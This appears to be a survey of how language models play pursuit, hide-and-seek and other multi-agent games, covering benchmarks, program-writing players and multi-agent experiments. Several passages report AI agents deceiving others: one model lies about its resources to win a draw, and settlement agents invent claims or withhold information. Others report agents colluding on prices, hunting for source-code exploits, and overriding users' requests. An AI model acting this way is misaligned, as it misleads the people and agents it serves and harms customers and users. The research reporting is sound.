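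The harness also determines what the model remembers. Ricci's harness starts the model afresh every turn and gives it the current view, the results of the previous turn and the messages so far. Memory can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of grid puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

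### Hiding from a seeker that knows the odds

A hider has to be unpredictable as well as able to read the board. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested unpredictability with a simplified game of hide-and-seek. Each round, the model names one of seven hiding places, knowing what happened in earlier rounds. The seeker is a program that calculates how likely the model is to name each place and searches the most likely one. An ideal hider picks every place with equal probability and escapes in six out of seven rounds (85.7%).

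West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1, trained only to continue text, with four aligned versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table gives the share of rounds in which each hider escaped.

| Version | Further training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Tulu-SFT | example answers | 40.9% | 53.1% |
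| Tulu-DPO | comparisons of better and worse answers | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tulu-Full | both of these and reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | Meta's own mixture of methods | 43.5% | 31.0% |

The seeker always searches the most likely place, so its success rate measures the average probability the model gave that place. The larger Llama-Instruct gave it 69%, compared with 24.5% for the base model and 14.3% for an ideal hider. The gap between Llama-Instruct and the ideal hider gives an exploitability of about 0.55 captures per round. The true figure may be higher, because the seeker looks only one round ahead and never tries to make the model more predictable.

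The aligned models showed similar habits outside the game. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, these models strongly preferred 7. When asked for ten numbers in a row, they usually avoided repeats, although a random list of ten most often contains three repeats. A hider that never returns to its last hiding place has the same weakness, since it leaves the seeker only six places to choose from.

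The test used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and measured the choice it made without reasoning first. A newer model might hide better, and one that could call a random number generator would have no difficulty.

### Reading the board and planning a route

A player that can see its opponent still has to read the board correctly and plan a route. Most tests of these skills have no opponent, which makes it easier to find the source of an error.

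In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes in two text formats, a list of the connections between cells and a grid of characters with "#" for a wall and "." for an open cell. The table shows the share of 50 mazes (5 by 5 cells) that each model solved when told to reason step by step.

| Model | List of connections | Grid of characters |
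|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% |

Three of the four models did far better with the list. The instructions also mattered, as Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of these mazes in either format when it was not told to reason. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format instead of a general understanding of space.

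The scores are harder to interpret because an answer counted only if it exactly matched one reference path. The mazes contained loops, so a model could find a valid route and still fail. This rule applied to both formats, so it cannot explain the gap between them by itself. However, four quite different models scored within eight points of each other on the grid of characters, which suggests that something besides their skill limited their scores.

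Stronger models can plan well from a text grid, but they often misread pictures of mazes. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on 100 maze pictures, some with no route to the goal, and accepted any of up to 50 shortest paths. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from the pictures and 90% when it received the correct grid as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 80%.

GPT-5.5 could read the pictures but needed reasoning to plan a path through most of the mazes. With reasoning switched off, it solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes but only seven of the other 92. At medium reasoning effort, it solved 96 of the 100. The models usually copied the picture into a text grid and tried paths one step at a time, even when instructed not to. This method takes many tokens on large boards. On ten separate mazes of 20 by 20 cells, GPT-5.5 solved only four and reached its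 token limit on some.

Arghal and colleagues evaluated single moves instead of whole routes. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on fully visible boards from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. A smaller share of its moves were optimal on larger boards and on boards with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the board, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply relying on familiar layouts. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could recover a rough map of the board, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal.

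Objects that resembled goals distracted the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it.

In that second version, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, because it could usually recover from a wrong step. Mistakes are harder to recover from in a chase. On the 5 by 5 board with rests, a pursuer can end every turn next to the evader, so the evader must find a safe reply each time. An evader that found one 97.2% of the time would survive 20 such turns only 57% of the time.

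Smaller models may be unable to locate the player on the grid. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three maze games. The researchers moved the player to a random empty cell and asked the model for the player's coordinates. The smallest model never got them right, and the larger ones did better but still poorly. This is consistent with *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which covers more than a hundred simple video games in text form and lists spatial misalignment and inconsistent rule-following among the typical problems of language models.

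Jiwatode and colleagues then let the models play. Averaged over all models and settings, the win rate fell from about 40% on the easiest level to 12% on the hardest. Letting the models reason before answering raised the win rate by about 36 percentage points. The researchers also tried adding causal context, a structured summary of what each action changes, what earns points and what ends the game. This made little difference overall, although it helped the largest model.

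Planning five or ten moves at once also improved results and saved time, but only the player moves on these boards. Against an evader that reacts, a ten-move plan could be out of date after one move.

Models can do well if the harness handles the geometry. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 divided up goals on a grid without a central planner. When their instructions included explicit numbers, they finished almost as quickly as an optimal solver, and faster than agents that chose greedily or at random.

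### Separating navigation from judgment

A language model can lose a game against others because it misjudged its opponents or because it navigated badly. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a planning aid to separate these two causes. The game, modelled on Among Us, has more than two players. Crewmates walk around a grid of rooms completing tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the tasks and eliminate crewmates. The planning aid runs a standard shortest-path algorithm and adds the best next action to each agent's instructions.

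The first experiment had seven crewmates and no impostors, on a map of four rooms with 10 by 10 cells each. Without the planning aid, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only half of its tasks. Agents often walked back and forth, spun or opened and closed the same door. With the aid, every model improved, and GPT-OSS-120B completed all its tasks. Most of the other models still took more than twice as many steps as necessary, although their instructions included the best next action. Part of their difficulty was therefore in following the instructions.

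In the second experiment, five crewmates controlled by one model faced two impostors controlled by another, with the planning aid on. The six models were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4-reasoning 14B. The crewmates periodically voted on who the impostors were, based only on what each had seen. On average, 29.9% of votes named an impostor, compared with 33% expected from random voting.

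The votes are better evidence of poor social reasoning than the final results. Impostors won about 93% of the time, but Shindo and colleagues attribute this partly to crewmates who could not finish their tasks in time, so the planning aid had not fully removed the navigation problem. However, an agent that saw nothing suspicious can only guess how to vote, so a player that makes perfect use of the same observations would be a fairer standard than chance. An exact solution provides that standard in a small chase game.

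### Contests between language models

In SnakeBench, an early contest run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, pairs of language models steered snakes on a shared grid in about 2,800 games. Most of the models lost track of the board or their own position, so the games revealed little about strategy.

In Age of LLM, a more demanding game, two models play on a board of 13 by 7 cells. Each has a base and sees only the cells near its own units and buildings. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear weapon, which requires enough uranium, a finished silo and a scout that has found the enemy base. The game depends on finding a hidden target before the opponent does, although it is not a chase.

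In Ricci's tests, 15 models played 54 matches, and the harness rejected 295 of their 5,258 actions (5.6%) as illegal. About 58% of these errors involved the state of the board: 101 actions targeted cells the player could not see, 55 used units that did not exist or belonged to the opponent, and 14 attacked cells with no enemy on them. Ricci interprets the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model keeps track of hidden information. Since the harness gives the model no record of the board in earlier turns, many of these errors may instead be misreadings of the current view.

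GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, Gemini 3.5 Flash won eight of ten, Claude Fable 5 two of three, Claude Opus 4.8 five of nine, and Grok 4.3 none of four. This ranking is tentative because the models faced different opponents and pairs did not systematically replay matches with the sides swapped. The models also played few matches, and even seven wins out of seven are consistent with a true win rate as low as 59%. Models that made fewer illegal actions tended to score higher, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of illegal actions, at 1.1%, but lost three of its five matches.

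A nuclear launch decided 78% of the 36 matches played under comparable rules. The four tank victories came faster, after an average of 12.3 turns compared with 18.9. Ricci suggests the models tried to win with tanks too rarely, but nobody has solved the game, so it is unclear whether more tank attacks would have won more matches. The instructions in these matches also advised the models to scout early and push tanks forward, which may have influenced their choices.

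In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro used hidden information to its advantage. It had 24 of the 25 units of uranium needed for a launch, but it told GLM 5.2 that it had all 25 and offered a draw. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted. This was the only draw in the 54 matches.

In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), language models direct teams of robots, and conventional control software steers them. The chase takes place on an open plane instead of a grid. Four pursuers defend a region against one to four evaders. Each team's planner has information only about the opponents its robots can see. Every three or five simulated seconds, the planner gives each robot a role. Pursuers can guard the edge of the region, scout, work with a teammate to capture an evader, or ram one, which also disables the pursuer. Evaders can attack or flee.

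The results cover Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. They exclude a sixth model that was tested, Qwen3-30B, because it often failed to answer in the required format. Llama 3.3 70B relied mostly on ramming and let evaders into the region most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred joint captures and made more of them than any other model, while GPT-5 Nano let evaders in least often.

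A simple rule-based planner did about as well as the language models. It made more captures than every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, and it let evaders break through less often than three of the five models did.

Each model planned for both teams, so the results are hard to interpret. A low rate of break-ins can mean that a model defends well or that it attacks badly. Cross-play, with each model's pursuers facing every other model's evaders, would distinguish between these explanations.

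A second experiment added pictures, and some errors again came from perception. Some apparent attackers were birds or civilian drones, which the planner had to distinguish from hostile drones. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never sent a robot after a bird, but all three confused civilian drones with hostile ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, 134 times in 80 games.

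### The newest models

Most of these studies used models that are no longer the strongest. The best recent evidence on grid games comes from ARC-AGI-3, where the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level.

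The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026 and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Other recent models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

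The harness still matters for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between turns. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

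These models can read a grid, work out its rules and plan a route, which many of the models above could not do reliably. But ARC-AGI-3 is a single-player benchmark. The guards and moving patrols in one game, a maze, follow fixed rules, so a player can treat them as part of the board. A high score doesn't show that a model can play against an opponent that adapts, or that it can randomize when it needs to.

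No one appears to have published a test of the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on a two-player chase with a known exact solution. Such a test would be easy to run. On the 10 by 10 board without rests, for example, the odd-or-even rule gives the winner from every starting position. A researcher could have a model play either role against a perfect opponent and count how often it wins from positions where it can force a win. The 2 by 2 chase with simultaneous moves would also test whether the model can play unpredictably.

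## What happens when language models write the players' programs?

A language model can play a chase by writing a program that chooses the moves, then revising it between games based on how well it did. The evader's sidestep rule for the 5 by 5 board, for example, fits in a few lines of code, so the model only has to get it right once instead of applying it correctly on every turn. The program can also call a random number generator, which gets around the models' trouble making unpredictable moves.

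Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of individual moves a little at a time, whereas a single edit to a program can change the pursuer's move in most positions. For example, an edit can replace "steer towards where the evader is" with "steer towards where it will be". Revising programs is therefore a search over whole strategies, and the language model uses its general knowledge to choose which ones to try.

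### Programs compared with direct play

Writing a program helps most when the game keeps running while the player thinks. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* on 170 tasks from 34 such computer games. None of the tasks is a two-player chase. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs that received only the screen as input, and it could test and revise them in up to eight one-minute runs. On average the programs got 47.8% of the way to the goal, compared with 30.9% for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to play such games directly.

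In that comparison, both the method and the size of the model differed. Qwen3.8-27B was also tested with both methods on a subset of 31 mostly harder tasks. Its programs reached 32.3% and its direct play 26.5%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points, so the true difference could be zero. Each programming run also counted only its best attempt, while direct play had a single, longer attempt.

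The gain in speed is much clearer. One program for the number puzzle 2048 chose its moves in about 5 milliseconds, while Qwen3.8-27B took about four seconds to answer a typical request when it played directly.

### Car Tag

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) applied the idea to Car Tag, a version of Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game played on an unbounded plane instead of a grid. The pursuer moves 0.01 units per step and the evader 0.006. The pursuer's minimum turning radius is 0.1 units, so a full circle takes it about 63 steps, while the evader can change direction instantly.

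The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. If it succeeds after *n* steps, the evader scores *n*/1000 and the pursuer scores 1 − *n*/1000. A capture at step 250 gives the pursuer 0.75 and the evader 0.25, and an evader that lasts all 1,000 steps scores 1. The two scores add up to 1, so this is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Each match consists of 100 games from random starting positions, and the result is the average score.

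GPT-4o wrote the players as Python programs. It started from two simple human-written programs, a pursuer that steers toward the evader's current position and an evader that turns in a random direction every 20 steps. It repaired each new program until the program ran quickly and finished a trial game without crashing. Each method stopped after producing 250 programs per side.

Dharna and colleagues compared a baseline with three variants of this procedure that differ in what the model sees and which programs they keep.

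| Method | What the model sees | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | the current pursuer and evader, and their score against each other | one program per side |
| Novelty search | a pursuer and an evader from the archive, their score, and similar programs, with a request for something different | every program judged new, however badly it plays |
| Quality-diversity | the same as novelty search | every program judged new; otherwise the better of the program and its closest relative in the archive |
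| Open-loop baseline | the previous program, without a score | one program per side |

Vanilla self-play resembles policy-space response oracles where each new policy is trained against only the latest opponent. Methods also differ in which programs they build on. *PolicyEvolve* (2025), for instance, starts each new round from the three programs with the highest Elo ratings.

The two archive methods judge a program's novelty by first converting it into a list of 64 numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. They then find the program's nearest neighbours in the archive and ask the language model whether the new program is truly different from them. This measures how much the programs differ as text, which may not match how differently they play. In the 2 by 2 chase, for example, "always move clockwise" and "from the top left, go right, down, left, up and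 repeat" describe the same player.

### What the programs achieved

The programs used methods from many parts of computer science and control theory. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path with linear regression or a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Others searched ahead through possible moves or used an evolutionary algorithm to choose a heading. The strongest evaders were simple, unlike the strongest pursuers. One type estimated the pursuer's next position and moved away from it.

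Dharna and colleagues then played the best pursuer and evader from each method against each other and against human-designed programs. The best pursuers from quality-diversity, vanilla self-play and the open-loop baseline all outperformed two human-designed pursuers. The quality-diversity evader matched the human-designed Turn90, and vanilla self-play produced the evader with the highest Elo rating. Novelty search and the open-loop baseline struggled to produce good evaders.

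The researchers conclude that only quality-diversity produced strong players for both roles, which is hard to reconcile with vanilla self-play having produced the top-rated evader. Their statistical tests also could not rule out that the differences between the champions were due to chance.

The evidence on variety is stronger. The researchers placed all the programs on a map of 625 cells according to their embeddings and counted how many cells each method filled. Over three runs per method, the two archive methods filled significantly more cells than the other two (p = 0.004 for pursuers and 0.007 for evaders). Quality-diversity had the highest average score for variety and playing strength combined, but its lead was significant only for evaders.

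The main thing missing is a perfect opponent to test the programs against. Dharna and colleagues had no shared benchmark, so they measured strength against a pool of human-designed programs and programs from their own experiments. But the state of Car Tag consists of only two numbers, the evader's position as seen from the car. Dividing that plane into small squares and working backwards from the captures would give a nearly perfect player for each role. Testing the 250 programs against these players would show how much room for improvement the programs left.

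### Reading the players

The clearest advantage of these programs over a neural network is that people can read them. The paper prints several, and readers can learn things from them that the ratings don't show.

One evader uses Q-learning to learn during the chase. Because of a sign error, its reward is the negative of its distance from the pursuer, so it learns to approach the pursuer instead of fleeing. The program still runs without crashing, which is what the trial game checks, and its unusual text would help it count as new.

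Another evader's program places an imaginary obstacle beside it and steers away from both the obstacle and the pursuer. Because the obstacle is always at the same angle and the program weights both directions equally, the evader always runs at 67.5 degrees to the line leading straight away from the pursuer. The program's comments describe "dynamic obstacles", which makes the strategy sound much more sophisticated than it is. Turn90 may follow a similar rule, judging by its name.

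A pursuer based on tree search has a different kind of weakness. When it simulates the future, it assumes that the evader keeps moving in the direction the pursuer is facing. That is reasonable while the evader flees straight ahead, but wrong as soon as the evader uses its main advantage in this game, turning sideways. A reader can trace this flaw to a line of code, which would not be possible with a neural network, though an opponent trained to exploit the network might still find the flaw.

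A readable program has a drawback in a contest, because an opponent that obtains it can study it and prepare. If the program never randomizes, the opponent can also run a copy and predict every move.

### Hide-and-seek with a written playbook

*AgentGarten* puts one hider and one seeker in a physics simulation instead of a grid, with movable boxes and ramps like those in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The players are copies of a pretrained model, GPT-6 Astra. They see first-person images that a video model generates from the simulation's geometry, and they receive no coordinates. To act, a player submits a short Python program that moves it or handles an object, then looks at the result. Each program is more like a long move than a complete policy, because the model writes new ones throughout the game.

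Only a playbook carries over from one game to the next. It is a folder of short notes, with one lesson per file, and some notes contain code. Each role has its own playbook, which starts empty. After every round of five games, each role reviews its programs and what it saw, works out what went wrong, and adds notes. The players in the next round read the notes and decide which ones apply.

Hiders were moving panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). The 2019 agents needed millions of games to learn the same two tactics. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

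The researchers caution against reading this as an efficiency ratio. The 2019 agents received exact positions, but they started with random networks and had to learn that objects can block a view. GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of what walls and ramps are for, but had to learn how to carry out the plan from images alone.

The game is also simpler than the original because the hider prepares the scene, then hands control to the seeker and cannot respond during the search. The researchers describe a single recorded run and give no win rates. They also did not test players who began every round without notes, so the extra attempts may have contributed more than the playbook.

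The same procedure improved results in four other worlds, though with only one game per round. Two of them resemble games in earlier sections. In one, two cars, each with its own driver, had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge, and their time fell from 71 seconds in round 1 to 41 in round 4. In the other, two dogs had to drive four sheep into a pen. They penned three in round 1 and all four in every later round. But scores can vary widely for no obvious reason. A loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 in successive rounds.

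### Leagues for submitted players

All of these studies use their own opponents. In a public league, other people supply the opponents and have every reason to look for weaknesses. In *Lantern*, run by the independent research lab Softmax, two teams of three play hide-and-seek in a dark warehouse. The hiders have 30 seconds with the lights on to push crates into a fort and lock them. The seekers then have 75 seconds to search with torches, and they find a hider by touching it or keeping it in a beam for half a second. Breaking a locked crate takes a seeker three seconds and makes a lot of noise.

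The teams then swap roles on the same layout, which cancels out any advantage the layout gives one side. If *f* is the share of the time that a team's hiders stayed hidden, team A's score against team B is

0.5 + 0.5 × (*f*_A − *f*_B)

so a team that stays hidden 60% of the time against an opponent's 40% scores 0.6. The two teams' scores add up to 1.

A policy in *Lantern* is a written strategy, not a program. Every five seconds, the server sends each player's strategy and current view to Claude, which returns an order that ordinary software carries out. A seeker therefore gets about 15 orders per search. Because entrants share the same model and controls, differences in their results should come mostly from their strategies. Other games on the platform accept complete programs. Softmax also hosts a farming game that uses the unmodified simulator from a programming contest on Kaggle, so the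 same program can enter both.

*Lantern* has few results so far. The standings list seven entries at round 406, with further rounds on hold, and the leader is less than six rating points ahead of the runner-up. If the ratings work like Elo ratings, that lead predicts a score of about 51%. For a player's author, the platform's private test matches may be more informative than the ladder. Softmax lets authors test a policy in cross-play against opponents they choose before they enter it.

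### Recall or discovery?

A strategy that is new to a game may already appear in the model's training data, and Dharna and colleagues suspect this happened in their own results. Their open-loop baseline received no feedback on how well its programs performed, yet its best pursuer was among the strongest. They suggest that GPT-4o had already learned most of the relevant control methods from textbooks and public code, so prompting it repeatedly was enough. Selection also helped, because the tournament picked the baseline's champion from 250 attempts.

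They also ran a search without a language model, which started from the same two programs and changed the code at random. With ordinary text edits, none of the resulting programs ran. With edits designed by hand for this game, about half ran in small trials, but after 100,000 iterations the search had filled only four of the 625 cells on the map for pursuers and two for evaders. The search works because of the model's knowledge. That is fine if the aim is a strong player, but it weakens any claim that competition produced the strategies.

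The problem is worse in *AgentGarten*, because its tactics are the ones that made the 2019 experiment famous. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included descriptions of hiders building shelters and seekers using ramps. An unfamiliar game would be a better test. Isaacs's game about a police car that cannot turn left is already in the literature, but a researcher could change the speeds and the forbidden turns, solve the new game exactly, and count the starting squares from which each version of a program plays correctly. Because the solution would be unpublished, improvement from one version to the next would have to come from reasoning and feedback.

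Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, came closer to separating the two, though in a game without a board. They used policy-space response oracles, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing each new best response as a program. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Like the 2 by 2 chase, this game rewards predicting the opponent and being hard to predict. The method calls the model only while writing the programs, whereas a language model that plays directly needs 1,000 calls per match.

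The opponents in the final test were 43 programs, most of them entries to old rock-paper-scissors competitions. Gemini's best program combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent and simulated the opponent's predictions about it. It would have finished between second and third place in the competition. The competition's winners also kept many predictors and used whichever did best, so the design may well come from published accounts of them.

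Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably covers such strategies, but argue that the model still has to work out a reply to a particular mixture of opponents. One of their comparisons supports this argument. They asked for programs with and without a description of the current opponents, and allowed no revisions. Both versions did about equally well on average against the 43 test programs, winning roughly 130 more rounds than they lost. Against their toughest opponent, the programs written without the description lost by 614 rounds out of 1,000, while those written with it lost by only 67.

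## What do these games show about open-ended interaction between agents?

Language model agents increasingly work alongside other agents in settings with no board, turns or fixed end. A two-player chase game leaves out much of what happens in those settings, but makes it far easier to find out why an agent acted as it did.

### What a small board makes possible

A known solution is useful outside pursuit too. In Connect Four, the player who moves first can always force a win, so even a perfect program loses if its opponent goes first and makes no mistakes. Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours* reports an experiment in which four coding agents had three hours to build a program that learns the game. Playing first against a perfect solver, Claude Opus 4.7's program won in seven of eight trials, and no other agent's program won in more than two.

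Small games also let researchers change one thing at a time. Thomson Reuters describes a game by Tanaka and Pavlova in which AI agents exchange messages and vote on a question whose answer the researchers know. Accuracy fell as the number of agents grew, though the researchers had expected it to rise and then level off. They can now change who talks to whom, or the voting rule, and see which change affects the result.

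Two runs in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build and fight monsters, show how hard this is in a richer world. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes to defeat the game's final monster, the Ender Dragon, and died 605 times along the way. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to "Build a thriving civilization" and died 34 times.

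The death rate was about 5.6 per agent per hour in one run and 0.2 in the other. The runs differed in model, team size, goal and software, and each figure comes from a single run, so we can't tell why the death rates differed.

Some mechanisms that researchers isolated in small games also appear elsewhere. Agents that overfit to their training partners do badly with strangers in both meeting games and laser tag. Agents also exploit whatever their environment allows, as the seekers did with box surfing. In later Y Combinator experiments, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents played teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents at Bed Wars, a Minecraft team game, and Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defences. According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), the GPT agents looked for source code that would give them an advantage, while the Claude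 agents did not. Language models can search for exploits deliberately, whereas the seekers in 2019 found theirs through trial and error.

### Why two opponents cannot collude

Collusion is an agreement that leaves everyone who joins it better off than competing would. No such agreement exists in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the players agree on a plan that gives the pursuer *x* on average and the evader −*x*, and let *V* be the game value for the pursuer. The pursuer can secure at least *V* on its own by playing an equilibrium policy, so it gains from the plan only if *x* is greater than *V*. The evader can likewise secure at least −*V*, so it gains only if *x* is less than *V*, and no plan can meet both conditions.

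The proof depends only on the rewards, so it holds for honest and dishonest players, for players that talk constantly and for two copies of one model. It also holds over 1,000 games in a row, because the rewards still add up to zero. But it assumes that each player cares only about its own reward. If both also want to finish quickly, for example, they share an interest that the rewards don't include. A researcher who sees no collusion in a zero-sum chase has therefore learned nothing about whether the same agents would collude elsewhere.

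A third player makes collusion possible even if the rewards still add up to zero. In a game von Neumann analysed, each of three players names one of the others. If two name each other, they each gain half a point and the third loses one, so any two that agree beforehand always win.

Sellers who collude in a market gain at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents acted as sellers in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. All sellers had the same costs, and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

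A textbook version of the game shows why such prices can last. Suppose the cheapest seller gets every customer, sellers with equal prices share them, and the agreed price brings in a total profit of 1 per round. Each of *n* sellers then earns 1/*n* per round. A seller that undercuts the others slightly earns almost 1, but only once, because its rivals respond by cutting their prices to cost. With a discount factor of γ, keeping to the agreement is worth 1/(*n*(1 − γ)). This is at least 1 when

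γ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers can therefore sustain high prices if γ is at least 0.67, while eight need a γ of at least 0.875. Collusion gets harder as more sellers join, but agents that expect to meet again many times can still collude.

### Many agents with one job

Groups can also fail when their members' interests don't conflict. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the finished games were bad. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. With 80 agents, swarms of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

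Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Making the same choice would help players who want to meet, but it causes trouble when agents need to spread out. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited bandwidth, and all of them flooded it. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Random waiting times would have helped, for the same reason that random moves help in the 2 by 2 chase.

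More agents can also be an advantage. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The group with the forum used about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the lone agents. Within those areas, the two methods used a similar amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so each method found flaws the other missed.

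The agents in these experiments all worked for the same party. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each simulated user a separate agent, and the agents had to share resources such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

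No single fix worked in every setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages worked best, and it corrected more failed orders than running the task again. This suggests that many of those orders failed because an agent acted too early, not because the users wanted incompatible things.

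### Talking and keeping quiet

In a zero-sum chase, a careful player can ignore its opponent's messages and still get the game value. When the players' interests overlap, both sending a message and choosing not to send one can be valuable.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues study that decision in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In earlier tests, when language models deceived, their private notes almost always showed that they had planned to do so before they made a public commitment. Shi and colleagues asked whether this came from the models or from the tests. They had agents based on GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulated settlement, where the agents could write whatever they liked. They gave the agents their goals in a story that never mentioned deception or strategy.

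Across 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, agents deceived each other even when their goals were fully compatible. Deceptive messages made up 28.65% of all messages in those groups, compared with 21.65% when the agents competed and 19.31% when their goals were mixed. Competing agents deceived less often partly because they stopped talking and hoarded resources instead. In all groups, invented claims became two to seven times as common in later rounds, as the settlement ran low on supplies.

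Rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered rounds of planned deception by about four to one among agents with compatible goals, and the ratio was reversed among competing agents. In 61% to 93% of the planned rounds, agents sent no deceptive message because the plan was to withhold information. A game where every player must announce something each round cannot show this behaviour, and a program that checks messages for lies will miss it.

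Communication can also fail on the listener's side. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, when combined, favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

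In a separate test, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time even when the lies were frequent, while the weakest Sonnet model fell to 62%. Improving on the two tests requires opposite corrections, because an agent that trusts every report less would catch more liars but would also be more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows something important.

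### Goals and rules that agents can change

Both players in a chase know the goal, but the instruction "Build a thriving civilization" leaves the agents to decide what counts as success. The 50 agents in Y Combinator's Minecraft run sent about 5,900 messages and set up rations, permits and official posts. Ada, the first name in the agents' directory, became their leader. Four agents spent 11 minutes discussing who should be the only one to fertilize a wheat field, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026). The site calls the experiment a failure, and the agents ran short of food, but without a game value, nobody can say how much better another group could have done in three hours.

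A board game program also enforces the rules by rejecting or ignoring illegal moves, but agents that share a computer can change what the others are able to do. Anthropic tested this by telling three copies of a Claude model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without knowing about the others at first. The company based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

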